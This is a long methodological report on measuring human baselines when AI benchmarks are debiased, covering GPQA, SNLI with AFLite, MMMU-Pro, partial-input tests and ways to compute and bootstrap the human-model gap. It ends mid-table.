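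The paragraph on human evaluation often leaves out this kind of selection, so a reader has to check how the makers collected the questions. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks on human performance to any benchmark whose makers report a score and explain how they obtained it. They could meet that standard without mentioning that they had used earlier human answers to choose which questions to keep.

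The cheapest fix is to have new people answer random samples of both the questions that passed and those that failed. At $15 an hour and half a minute per answer, 1,000 answers would cost about $125 in wages. Reading the failed questions would also show how many were broken and how many were just hard.

### GPQA and its two groups of people

Selection can lower a human score as well as raise it. GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Two other experts and three skilled non-experts tried each question. GPQA Diamond, the version most often used to test models, contains 198 questions that the experts generally got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

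Accounts of the exact rule differ. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), both experts had to be right. But David Rein, one of GPQA's makers, says in NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* that one expert could be wrong if they had made a clear mistake.

Under either rule, these experts' and non-experts' own answers are useless as a baseline for Diamond. The experts would score close to 100%, and the non-experts could not score above 33%, since at most one of the three got each question right. If three people guessed at random, their answers would average 16.7% on the questions that at most one of them got right, below the 25% that a new guesser would average on the same questions.

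The published scores avoid that mistake but can lead readers to compare results from different sets of questions. Rein writes that experts scored 65% on the complete GPQA set, before any filtering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists the same 65% beside the 198 Diamond questions in its benchmark guide, *All evaluations*. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert baseline of 69.7% for Diamond, next to Gemini 3 Pro's score of 92.9%. Comparing that 92.9% with 65% probably exaggerates the model's lead, because the experts lost points on flawed or disputed questions that Diamond leaves out.

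OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a retest in which newly recruited experts with PhDs answered GPQA Diamond questions. OpenAI's o1 scored about 78%, becoming the first model to outscore these experts. The new experts therefore missed more than a fifth of the questions, although the original experts had got nearly all of them right. Some of that difference may come from how closely each person's field matched the questions. Models have since far surpassed o1, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated.

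There is a strong case for selecting questions by expert agreement, because a question probably has one right answer if a second expert independently reaches the writer's answer. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the writer, the expert admitted a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate on the complete set from 65% to 74%. Rein estimates that up to 26% of the unfiltered questions may still be flawed.

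GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, so repeating the whole process is unrealistic. But Rein estimates that an expert takes roughly 15 minutes to answer a question and that pay averages almost $100 an hour. At those rates, getting one new expert answer to every Diamond question would cost about $5,000.

### Scores from old labels

Many datasets include several people's labels for each question and use the most common label as the key. After filtering such a dataset, researchers can get a human score for the remaining questions by counting how often the original labels match the key. Le Bras and colleagues did this for SNLI after filtering it with AFLite, using the dataset's five labels per question.

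Marking people's labels against an answer key that those same labels helped decide can inflate the human score. Suppose five people label a two-option question by flipping coins, and the majority answer becomes the key. The majority has 3.44 of the five votes on average, so their labels match the key 69% of the time. A sixth person flipping a coin would match it 50% of the time.

This inflation doesn't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, because it is larger on ambiguous questions. Take the clear and ambiguous questions from the earlier example, with a key set by the majority of five labels:

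| | Old labels match the key | A new person matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Ambiguous questions | 70.2% | 53.7% |

If debiasing raised the share of ambiguous examples from 20% to 50%, a new person's score would fall by 12.4 points, but the fall calculated from the old labels would be only 7.4 points.

Researchers can remove the inflation by marking each person's labels against the other people's labels. The makers of SQuAD 1.1, a reading test in which people mark the words in a passage that answer a question, similarly treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the key. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, think this probably gave people too low a score. A key made from two or three workers' answers contains their mistakes, and a careful person loses points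 for disagreeing with them.

Old labels also reflect the conditions under which people produced them. SQuAD's workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. Work done at that pay and pace may be adequate for labelling, but it is a poor test of how well people can read.

Reusing existing labels as human answers is free, covers every question, and gives a score both before and after filtering. The usual sign of reuse is a human score for a whole dataset with no description of recruiting people to answer it. Le Bras and colleagues disclose the source of their human score in a footnote. The cheapest improvement is to mark each label against the others for the same question, but collecting new answers to a random sample of questions is better because it also avoids the conditions the original annotators worked under.

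Reusing old human answers is safe if they weren't used to choose the questions or set the answer key, and if the questions haven't changed. One step behind MMMU-Pro's human scores meets these conditions, but the later steps don't.

### MMMU-Pro's estimate

In the original human study for *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 questions in their subject and could consult textbooks. These students are the "experts" in the results.

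Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) then made the benchmark harder in *MMMU-Pro*. They deleted questions that text-only models could answer, increased the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version in which the whole question appears inside a photo or screenshot. They did not test people again. The human scores are based on the 577 questions, out of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, that came from the set the students had answered.

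| Version | Worst students | Medium students | Best students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 69.1 |
| After deletions, four options | 75.4 | 82.1 | 88.6 | 64.7 |
| Up to ten options | 73.0 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 54.0 |
| Question inside an image | 73.0 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 49.7 |

The human scores in the second row are sound for the 577 questions. They come from students' real answers, and the questions were selected using models' test results, so the students' luck did not affect the selection. There are no human answers to the other 1,153 questions.

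The third row is an estimate. The students had to write out how they reached their answers, and Yue and colleagues assumed that every correct answer with a written solution would still be correct with ten options. They treated answers without a solution as guesses, and credited some of them as correct:

estimated correct = correct with a solution + (number without a solution)² / total

The medium students had 462 correct answers with a solution and 45 answers without one. The formula counts 45² / 577, or about 4, of those 45 as correct, which gives a total of 466 out of 577, or 80.8%. With four options, the students got 12 of the 45 right, so the whole estimated fall of 1.3 points comes from counting eight fewer of these answers as correct.

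The formula is odd, because the chance of guessing right among ten options is one in ten, whatever share of answers lacks a solution. This makes little difference here, because a one-in-ten chance would credit 4.5 answers. The assumption about written solutions matters much more, because it means the medium score could not have fallen below 462 out of 577 (80.1%), however misleading the new options were.

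Real students might well have lost more. A student who makes a small error may still pick the right option from four because it is the closest to their answer, but ten options can include one that matches the error. A student can also write a sensible solution that relies on ruling out three options, and with ten options they would have six more to rule out. Yue and colleagues argue that the core content and difficulty of the questions are unchanged, but a new test would be needed to find out whether that is true for people. Their other assumption, that people can read a question in a screenshot about as well as in plain text, is much more plausible.

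So GPT-4o's 10.7-point drop with the extra options was measured, while the students' 1.3-point drop comes mostly from the assumption. Yue and colleagues explain that they estimated the human scores to avoid the cost of another expert study, and they publish the counts so readers can check the work. But their main results table labels the scores "Human Expert" without marking them as estimates. One clue that they are estimates is that all three scores are identical, to a tenth of a point, in two very different conditions.

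*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a more transparent way to present such figures. The standard calls for model reports without a human baseline to explain why they lack one and how any substitute, such as an expert judgement, was derived.

A small retest would replace the assumption with data. New students could answer a random sample of the questions, split into two lists as for any rewritten questions. The difference between their scores with four options and with ten would show how much the extra options lower human scores.

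### Retesting a sample

Researchers often test people on only a sample of the questions, which can reintroduce selection bias depending on how it is done. For six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language tests, the makers tested people on 100 random questions each. Declerck and colleagues object that people and models answered different sets, with people seeing only about 3% of the questions in one task. If the sample is random, this makes the human score less precise but doesn't bias it.

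SuperGLUE's human score is a majority vote of five workers, all of whom had scored at or above the median in a training round. It therefore reflects the performance of a panel of higher-scoring workers rather than that of a typical worker.

An audit after revisions also needs a new sample. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts, removed or revised questions after a first audit, then ran a second audit on a different sample of 200. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. Re-auditing the first sample would mainly have shown whether the known problems had been fixed. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about ±5 points, which is small enough to tell a sound benchmark from a badly flawed one but too large to detect a small drop in human scores after debiasing.

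## What people score when part of the question is hidden

Researchers usually give partial-input tests only to models. If people answer the same reduced questions, their score shows how many a solver can get right from ordinary knowledge. Most people can guess the colour of a fire hydrant without seeing the photo, so a model that does the same may not have learned anything about the benchmark. When a model scores much higher than people on the reduced questions, ordinary knowledge can't explain the difference. The model may have learned regularities of the dataset, such as which answers are common, or its training data may have included facts that those people don't know.

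### Ordinary knowledge and answer frequencies

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) tested people and models on the original VQA dataset, for which crowd workers wrote questions about photos. Three other workers answered each question in their own words without seeing the photo. The models were small neural networks trained on the dataset's questions and answers. An answer got full credit if at least three of the ten people who had seen the photo also gave it.

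| | Yes/no | Numbers | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no photo | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 40.8 |
| Commonest answer for the type of question | 71.0 | 35.8 | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| Best network, no photo | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| People with the photo | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 83.3 |

A rule that always gives the most common answer for each type of question ("how many", "what color" and so on) requires only a count of the dataset's answers, not knowledge of the world. It scores ten points higher than people on number questions, where "2" makes up 26% of the answers. On the "other" questions, people score more than twice as high as the rule, because ordinary knowledge helps more there. The network does well on both kinds, so its ten-point overall lead over people probably comes largely from the dataset's answer frequencies.

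Without the photo, people score 67.6% on yes/no questions. Agrawal and colleagues note that this is better than chance, but it is lower than the 70.8% from always answering "yes". Always answering "yes" scores that high, although only 59% of the yes/no answers are "yes", because both "yes" and "no" can get full credit when the people who saw the photo disagreed. For the same reason, a coin flip would score above 50%.

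In three other studies, models also outscored people when part of the question was hidden. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) used DAQUAR, a set of questions about photos of indoor scenes. *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) had one group of five workers answer four-option questions without the photos and another group answer them with the photos, then scored each group's majority vote. *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data* (Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues, 2016) used film descriptions written for blind audiences, with one word removed from each. For 569 of these, three workers chose the missing word from a searchable list.

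| Benchmark | People, no image or video | Text-only model | People with image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAQUAR | 7.3 | 17.2 | 50.2 |
| Visual7W, questions with text answers | 35.3 | 46.2 | 96 |
| Film descriptions | 30.2 | 34.4 | 68.7 |

The text of the DAQUAR paper gives 7.86% as people's score without images, but its results table lists 7.34% and gives 7.86% as the score of an earlier system. The lower figure is probably right, and the model scores well above both.

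DAQUAR answers are free text, so people might have lost points for using a different word from the answer key. Malinowski and colleagues also report a score that gives credit for close synonyms. On this measure, people rise to 13.2% and the text-only model to 22.8%. The model's lead is almost unchanged at just under ten points, so wording is unlikely to explain it.

The lead on film descriptions is less certain because it is only 4.2 points, and the human score has a margin of error of about ±4.

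In Visual7W, the model's lead over people varies a lot with question type. Without the photo, the model scored 69.3% on "when" questions and people scored 39.3%. On "why" questions, the model scored 49.1% and people scored 43.9%, their best result on any type. Zhu and colleagues think people can often infer reasons from common sense. A simpler text-only model scored 35.4% on "why" questions, well below people.

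Solvers who score similarly without the photo can differ greatly in how much they use it. On "why" questions, seeing the photo raised people's score from 43.9% to 92.7%, but the model's only from 49.1% to 51.3%. With the 25% chance level subtracted from each score, people's score without the photo was 28% of their score with it, and the model's was 92%.

Visual7W's wrong options may also have lowered people's scores. The workers who wrote them knew the right answer but hadn't seen the photo, and had to invent plausible alternatives. These would naturally appeal to someone else guessing without the photo. A trained model can instead favour the option that most resembles right answers elsewhere in the dataset.

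### Missing paragraphs in HotpotQA

People can also do well on reduced questions, and then the benchmark's makers have a different problem to fix. HotpotQA is a reading test with many questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which are presented with eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) gave graduate students in language processing 200 questions in which one paragraph leads to the other. One group saw all ten paragraphs, and the other saw nine, without the paragraph that was supposed to lead to the answer. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

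The students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with nine. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one paragraph is about an animal, the bonobo, and it includes the old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so a reader can answer without finding out which animal lives in the reserve.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions of this kind. In 35%, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out, and in 26%, part of the question was enough to find the answer. Another 8% needed only one paragraph to begin with, and 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers.

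Only 27% of the questions required both paragraphs, and even that figure may overstate how much the missing paragraph mattered. If the students had scored nothing on those questions and 87 on the rest, their average would have been about 64. They scored 82, so they must have answered many of those questions correctly, perhaps by choosing between a few candidates or by already knowing the missing fact.

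A BERT model that read each paragraph separately scored 67.1 on the full set of validation questions. That set includes other types of question, so the model's score can't be compared directly with the students' 82.1. The students' score is still useful on its own because it shows that they could find the answers in the paragraphs without learning the dataset's patterns.

The natural fix is to choose irrelevant paragraphs that mislead the model. When Min and colleagues did this, BERT's score fell to 46.8, but retraining on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.1. They report no human scores for the new paragraphs, so it isn't clear whether people could still answer the questions without the missing paragraph.

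### An option to abstain

In all of these studies, solvers had to guess. REVEAL, a newer benchmark, sometimes lets them decline to answer, which changes what the score measures. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, asked which action came first or last in a cooking video, or in what order the actions happened. They altered the videos by making every frame black, substituting an unrelated video, or shuffling the steps.

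Each question had four options. For black and unrelated videos, the right answer was "None of the above / Cannot determine from the video". For shuffled videos, the right answer was whatever the video showed, and there was no option to abstain. One of the wrong options was always the right answer for the original video.

| | Black | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 96.1 | 94.9 |
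| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3 | 72.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 14.2 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 18.1 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

The participants were five engineering and computer science students. Nobody told them the videos were altered, but they also took part in REVEAL's other tests and may have come to expect altered videos. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

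Random guessing would score 25% in every column, and many of the models' scores are lower. The models tended to answer according to the recipe's usual order. When they got a question wrong, they chose the original video's answer 56 to 70% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

The 100% that people scored on black videos shows that they noticed there was nothing to see. It doesn't show how often they could have guessed the recipe, so it is not a partial-input score in the earlier sense. They might well have guessed that "serve" comes last, for example. If they had abstained on every question and the researchers had marked them against the original videos, they would have scored zero.

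Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.7% of the questions about ten-second black videos wrong, and 71% of those errors were the original video's answer. It therefore gave the original answer to about 64% of the questions, which is an estimate of its ordinary blind score. The same estimate for GPT-5-nano is lower, at 32%, mainly because it abstained much more often. There is no comparable human figure because the people never guessed.

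A model can also have one of these abilities without the other. GPT-5-nano was the best model at recognising that a black video contained no answer, but it did no better than chance on shuffled videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed most of the shuffled videos correctly, yet nearly always named an action when the screen was black.

In another REVEAL test, Sethuraman and colleagues spread each frame of a video over several frames, each showing only thin strips of the picture. No information was lost, so abstaining was the wrong answer. People still scored 92% on questions about events over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% when it had to choose an answer and 8% when it could abstain.

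The 40% figure may depend little on the video, since a later Gemini model scored 40.3% on NExT-QA, the source of these questions, with no video. But the 8% may be too low, because a cautious model could abstain even when it has seen enough to answer. To measure how much a question gives away, researchers should require both people and models to guess. They can separately test whether solvers notice missing evidence, and should report how often people and models abstained.

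### Trained models and untrained people

The main objection to comparing these blind scores is that the models had studied the dataset and the people hadn't. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned from the training set which answers were likely. Maharaj and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the film descriptions, which professional writers wrote in a style the workers didn't know. For example, the missing word in "He ____ her" is "eyes", and some workers who saw the complete sentence and the clip thought the sentence made no sense.

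In the film study, the text-only model's score also depended on how much training data it had. It scored 20.7% on the validation questions when trained on a tenth of the data, well below the workers' 30.2% on the test questions. With all the data, it scored 33.8% on the validation questions and beat the workers on the test questions. Some of that improvement may have come from the model getting better at English, which the workers already knew.

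A model's lead could still come from dataset regularities, since a model can learn them by training on the dataset. But the objection makes the lead weak evidence about what people could do with the same preparation. The same is true of the text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions after training on 100,000 of them.

A model that answers from a prompt, without training on the benchmark, is a fairer match for untrained people, though its lead over them could still come from specialist knowledge or memorised questions. Balepur and colleagues don't always count it as a flaw when a model does well from the answer options alone. Researchers could give the same options to subject experts. If the experts also score well, they can probably use their knowledge to make sound inferences from the options, or the options contain cues that anyone could notice.

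For trained models, a fair version would let people study the dataset too:

1. Set aside some questions for training and others for testing, keeping questions about the same image or video together.
2. Give every participant the same reduced training questions. After each answer, show a random half of the participants the right one, and show the others nothing.
3. Test everyone on the reduced test questions without feedback or an option to abstain, and pay a bonus for right answers.
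4. Train the model on the same questions, and report its score after that many examples as well as after its full training.

The scores of the group without feedback show the effect of practice alone. The other group's extra points show how much people learn from the dataset's answers, much as the Test-set Stress-Test shows how much a model learns from them. The bonus matters because people may not try hard when they can only guess. In Visual7W, people answered twice as fast without the photos, though perhaps only because they had less to look at.

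With 50 people in each group and 40 test questions per person, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 5 points, if accuracy is near 40% and people vary about as much as in the earlier examples. That is small enough to detect an improvement as large as the model's 11-point lead in Visual7W. If people caught up with the model after a few hundred examples, its lead would probably come from simple patterns. If they didn't, the patterns might be too subtle or too numerous for people to learn that quickly, or the lead might depend on knowledge that people lack.

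None of these six studies reports training people with examples and feedback, though other studies may have done so. The benchmark's main human baseline should exclude anyone trained this way, because they will have practised its shortcuts.

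## Calculating the gap before and after

Testing people and a model on both the original and debiased questions produces four scores. There are three simple ways to calculate from them whether the human or the model score fell more, and each can mislead in a different way.

### Three measures

The human-model gap is the human score *H* minus the model score *M* on the same questions, so a positive gap means that people are ahead:

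gap = *H* − *M*

The gap change is the model's fall in score after debiasing minus the human fall:

gap change = (*M* before − *M* after) − (*H* before − *H* after)

The gap change is the gap after debiasing minus the gap before it. If human and model scores fall by the same number of points on the debiased questions, the gap change is zero.

The chance-adjusted ratio compares how far the model and people are above the chance level *c*:

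ratio = (*M* − *c*) / (*H* − *c*)

The ratio is 1 when the model matches people and 0 when it does no better than guessing. If *c* differs between the two versions of the benchmark, each ratio needs its own value of *c*.

Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, adjusts each question separately. A right answer counts as 1, and a wrong answer on a question with *K* options counts as −1 / (*K* − 1), so a random guesser averages zero. If all questions have the same number of options, dividing the model's average by the human average gives the ratio above. Otherwise the results can differ, because a wrong answer subtracts a full point on a two-option question but only 0.11 on a ten-option one. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) instead adjusts the score for each question format, using a chance level of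 one half for some formats and one third for others, and then averages the adjusted scores. Either method works as long as human and model scores are adjusted the same way.

### SNLI before and after AFLite

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, an inference dataset with three possible answers, by running AFLite on RoBERTa's embeddings. They then retrained RoBERTa on the filtered training questions and tested it on the filtered evaluation questions. The scores below come from their paper, but the gaps, gap changes and ratios were calculated from those scores for this report.

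| | Full SNLI | After AFLite | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 62.6 | 30.0 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 | 10.3 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 | 23.5 |
| Human-model gap | −4.5 | 15.2 | |
| Chance-adjusted ratio | 1.08 | 0.66 | |

RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to 15.2 points behind, a gap change of 19.7. With chance at one third, the ratios are

(92.6 − 33.3) / (88.1 − 33.3) = 1.08 before, and

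(62.6 − 33.3) / (77.8 − 33.3) = 0.66 after.

Some of RoBERTa's fall comes from having less training data, which usually lowers a model's score, rather than from losing shortcuts. The filter cut the training set from 550,000 questions to 92,000. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random 92,000 questions, it scored 88.3. Measured from that score, RoBERTa fell 25.7 points and the gap changed by 15.4. The starting ratio becomes 1.00, so with training sets of equal size, the model began level with people. I would quote the 15.4, with the 19.7 beside it.

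Two older models lost more than RoBERTa. BERT fell from 87.6 with the random training set to 57.0, widening its gap to the human baseline by 20.3 points. ESIM+ELMo, a network from before BERT, fell from 86.0 to 51.9, widening its gap by 23.8 points. RoBERTa might have been expected to lose the most, because AFLite used its embeddings to choose which examples to delete.

The random training set controls for the number of training questions but not for their content. People answered both test sets with the same preparation, while RoBERTa was trained on different questions each time. Training RoBERTa on all of SNLI and testing it on the filtered questions would be a closer match to the human comparison, but the results table doesn't include that score. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa did far better on the filtered test after training on the larger set. On SNLI, the missing score could be higher than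 62.6 because the model would have more training data, or lower because the shortcuts it learned would mislead it.

Le Bras and colleagues also filtered MultiNLI and QNLI, two other language datasets, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. The strongest models' scores fell by 16 to 24 points. Without human scores for these three datasets, we can't tell how much human performance would also fall.

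### Problems with the SNLI figures

#### The human score

The 88.1 and 77.8 scores come from old labels, not from a new test. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five labels for each pair they validated. The gold label, which serves as the answer key, is the one that appears at least three times among the five. About 2% of the pairs had no gold label.

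The human score is calculated from the same labels that set the answer key, so it can't fall below 60% however confusing the questions become, while the model would score 33% by guessing. The fall in the human score from 88.1% to 77.8% therefore looks small partly because it could have fallen by only about 28 points.

One of the five labels for each validated pair comes from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and the other four come from a pool of about 30 trusted workers. The writer was told to write, say, a definitely false caption, and so didn't have to work out the answer. Writers' labels match the gold label on 91.2% of all validated pairs, compared with 89.0% for individual labels overall.

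New people would probably lose more than 10.3 points on the filtered questions, which would make both gap changes smaller.

#### The remaining shortcuts

On the filtered set, RoBERTa still scores 48.5 when it sees only the hypotheses, which is 15 points above chance. It therefore achieves 52% of its above-chance score without reading the premise, down from 65% before filtering. Its full score of 62.6 still partly reflects shortcuts, and a cleaner set might widen the gap further.

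The 52% may be too high because the filter left many more pairs with the answer "open" than "false". Le Bras and colleagues don't give the proportions. If 45% of the remaining pairs were "open", always answering "open" would score 45%, and the hypothesis-only model would barely beat that. Using 45% instead of one third would also lower the ratio after filtering from 0.66 to 0.54.

#### Easy and disputed questions

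Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filtered set is somewhat harder for people too, perhaps because the filter removed genuinely easy questions. The filter also kept some questions with debatable answers. In one, the premise is that an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech. The official answer is "open", but many careful readers would say "true".

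Later work on stronger models points to the same difficulty. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on the unfiltered SNLI and four other inference datasets. They examined 40 MultiNLI predictions by the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, that did not match the answer key. Every one involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

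Mistakes in the answer key can account for a large part of a drop in score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) started with 10,000 photos from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for image classifiers, and kept only those that a group of models got wrong. A separate group of 36 models scored 72% on the whole set, 23% on the remaining photos, and 45% on the remaining photos whose labels passed a check. Removing the photos with doubtful labels therefore recovered 22 of the 49 points lost. AFLite deletes predictable questions and doesn't directly select those that models get wrong, so the effect on SNLI could be smaller.

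### Ceilings

The 100% limit on scores can create a gap change by itself. Suppose that people score 96% on a benchmark with free-text answers and a model scores 75%. The odds of a right answer are 24 to 1 for people and 3 to 1 for the model. Suppose also that debiasing removes no shortcuts but makes the questions harder, dividing everyone's odds by three. People's odds become 8 to 1, a score of 88.9%, and the model's become 1 to 1, a score of 50%. The model's score falls by 25 points and people's by 7.1, a gap change of 17.9 points. The ratio of the model's score to people's also falls, from 0.78 to 0.56, so adjusting for chance doesn't help.

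A ceiling can also hide a difference. If people and the model both score 99% with the shortcut, then 98% and 97% respectively without it, the gap grows by only one point. Yet people's odds of answering correctly have fallen to about half of what they were, and the model's to about a third. The questions may be too easy to show how much the model depended on the shortcut.

Psychologists know well that the choice of scale can affect whether two influences seem to interact. In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two influences that add up in the strength of a memory can seem to interact when the results are expressed as the share of words recalled. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about converting probabilities to other scales, which can make an interaction disappear.

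A real case comes from research on the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Some experiments found a larger blink when the first target was harder, and others didn't. According to *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, the scores converged near 100% in every experiment that found the effect and in none of the others.

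Repeating the calculation in odds is a quick way to check whether a ceiling effect explains the change in the gap. On SNLI, people and RoBERTa with the random training set both started at about 88%, so they were equally close to the ceiling. People's odds of a correct answer then fell to 47% of their starting value, and RoBERTa's fell to 22%. A ceiling effect therefore doesn't explain the 15.4-point change in the gap, though the problems with the human score remain.

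### Unequal chance levels

When debiasing changes the number of options, the chance level changes too, and so does the gap. Suppose a solver knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. A person who knows 80% of the answers scores 85% with four options and 82% with ten. The table shows two invented benchmarks, and this person knows 80% of the answers on both.

| What changes | Person | Model | Gap change | Ratio |
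|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options become ten; the model knows 40% both times | 85 → 82 | 55 → 46 | 6 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Ten options become four; the model's knowledge drops from 40% to 32% | 82 → 85 | 46 → 49 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.40 |

In the first case, the gap grows by six points although the model has lost only lucky guesses. In the second, the model can no longer answer a fifth of the questions it previously could, and the gap doesn't change. The ratio is right in both cases because the example assumes purely random guessing. It becomes unstable when people score close to chance.

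For tasks without answer options, researchers have to measure the chance level by running a random solver. Atari researchers do this for the human-normalised score, which has the same form as the chance-adjusted ratio but uses game points and a player that presses buttons at random. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games, mostly to make them simpler. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. Even a random player may score higher in that version, so the team ran random players on both the original and the altered games.

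Every type of agent that Blüml and colleagues tested did worse on the altered games overall, although one still scored above the human reference on average. That reference was an expert score from an earlier study, measured on the original games. To check whether the changes made the games harder for people, they separately tested 128 people on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Everyone played the original first, so practice may have raised their scores on the altered version.

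*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) used the original human score for all its altered games instead of testing people on them. It assumes that the changes hardly affect difficulty for people, but concedes that testing them would have been the correct approach. Because this assumption sets the human drop to zero, the change in the gap equals the model's drop.

### An interval for the gap change

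Researchers need to calculate the uncertainty of the change in the gap directly. They can't get a correct interval by combining the four scores' separate margins of error, because the same questions and people contribute to several of the scores.

#### Variation between questions

If the claim is only about the people who took part, the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions. For a single gap, let *d* be the share of people who got a question right minus the model's score on it. With *n* questions and an average difference *d̄*, the standard error is

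√( Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for people and a model. If both tend to fail on the same questions, the differences vary less and the interval is narrower.

For rewritten questions, *d* can be the gap on the new version minus the gap on the old one, which gives the standard error of the change in the gap. Questions about the same video or passage need a further correction because they are similar, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives formulas for this.

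*EgoIntent* reports an interval of this kind for one gap, the 16.9 points by which three people outscored the best closed model on 320 short video clips. The interval runs from 13.8 to 20.0 points. It comes from resampling the source videos while keeping the three people fixed, so, as in *EgoPass-Bench*, it doesn't cover variation between people.

#### Resampling questions and people together

For claims about people in general, Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a method that can account for variation in both people and questions. The answers are arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. The method draws rows at random with replacement, draws columns the same way, and keeps the answers where they cross. If a person is drawn twice and a question three times, that person's answer to that question, if there is one, counts six times (*Regression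 Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018).

Applied to a gap change, the method has five steps:

1. Draw as many people as took part, with replacement, and take each one's answers to both the original and the debiased questions.
2. Draw questions with replacement. Keep the two versions of a rewritten question together, and keep all questions about the same image or video together. If the makers only deleted questions, draw from the full original benchmark and calculate the debiased scores from the surviving questions in the draw.
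3. Calculate the human scores from the drawn people and questions, and the model's scores from the same drawn questions.
4. Calculate the gap change from these four scores.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If the model's score varies between training runs, as BERT's did on ARCT, step 3 should also draw a run at random.

The shortcut to avoid is drawing individual answers as if they were unrelated. Suppose that 30 people each answer the same 60 questions and score 80% on average. People's true scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the questions' difficulty has one of 15 points. Owen's formulas then give these margins for the human score:

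| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Drawing individual answers | ±1.8 points |
| True margin | ±4.8 points |
| Drawing people and questions | ±5.5 points |

The last method is slightly too cautious. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, cite a proof that no resampling method is exact for data of this kind. They show that resampling both people and questions gives a variance at most about three times the true one, so the interval is at most about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. They also extend the method to more than two sources of variation, which would suit a study with several testing sites as well.

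Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, applies the idea to people's ratings of original and altered pictures. Each result that involves human ratings has an interval from 10,000 draws of both participants and scenes. For results about the image generators alone, Fukiage draws only scenes.

Resampling can't make up for having very few people. Resampling three people gives only ten different combinations, and on average it understates the variance between people by a third. With only two or three people, it is more honest to show each person's score and limit the claim to them.

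For SNLI, only the uncertainty from the choice of questions can be estimated, and only roughly. If the filter removed the same proportion of the 10,000 evaluation questions as of the training questions, about 1,700 remain, and the margin on the change in the gap is roughly ±2.5 points. Chance variation in the choice of questions can't explain a change of 15.4 points. Including the variation between workers would require knowing who gave each label.

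### The results table

The table lists what a before-and-after comparison should report, with the SNLI figures as an example. "Missing" marks a figure that readers need but Le Bras and colleagues don't give in their comparison. The row on people is a short version of what *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | About 9,800 | Missing |
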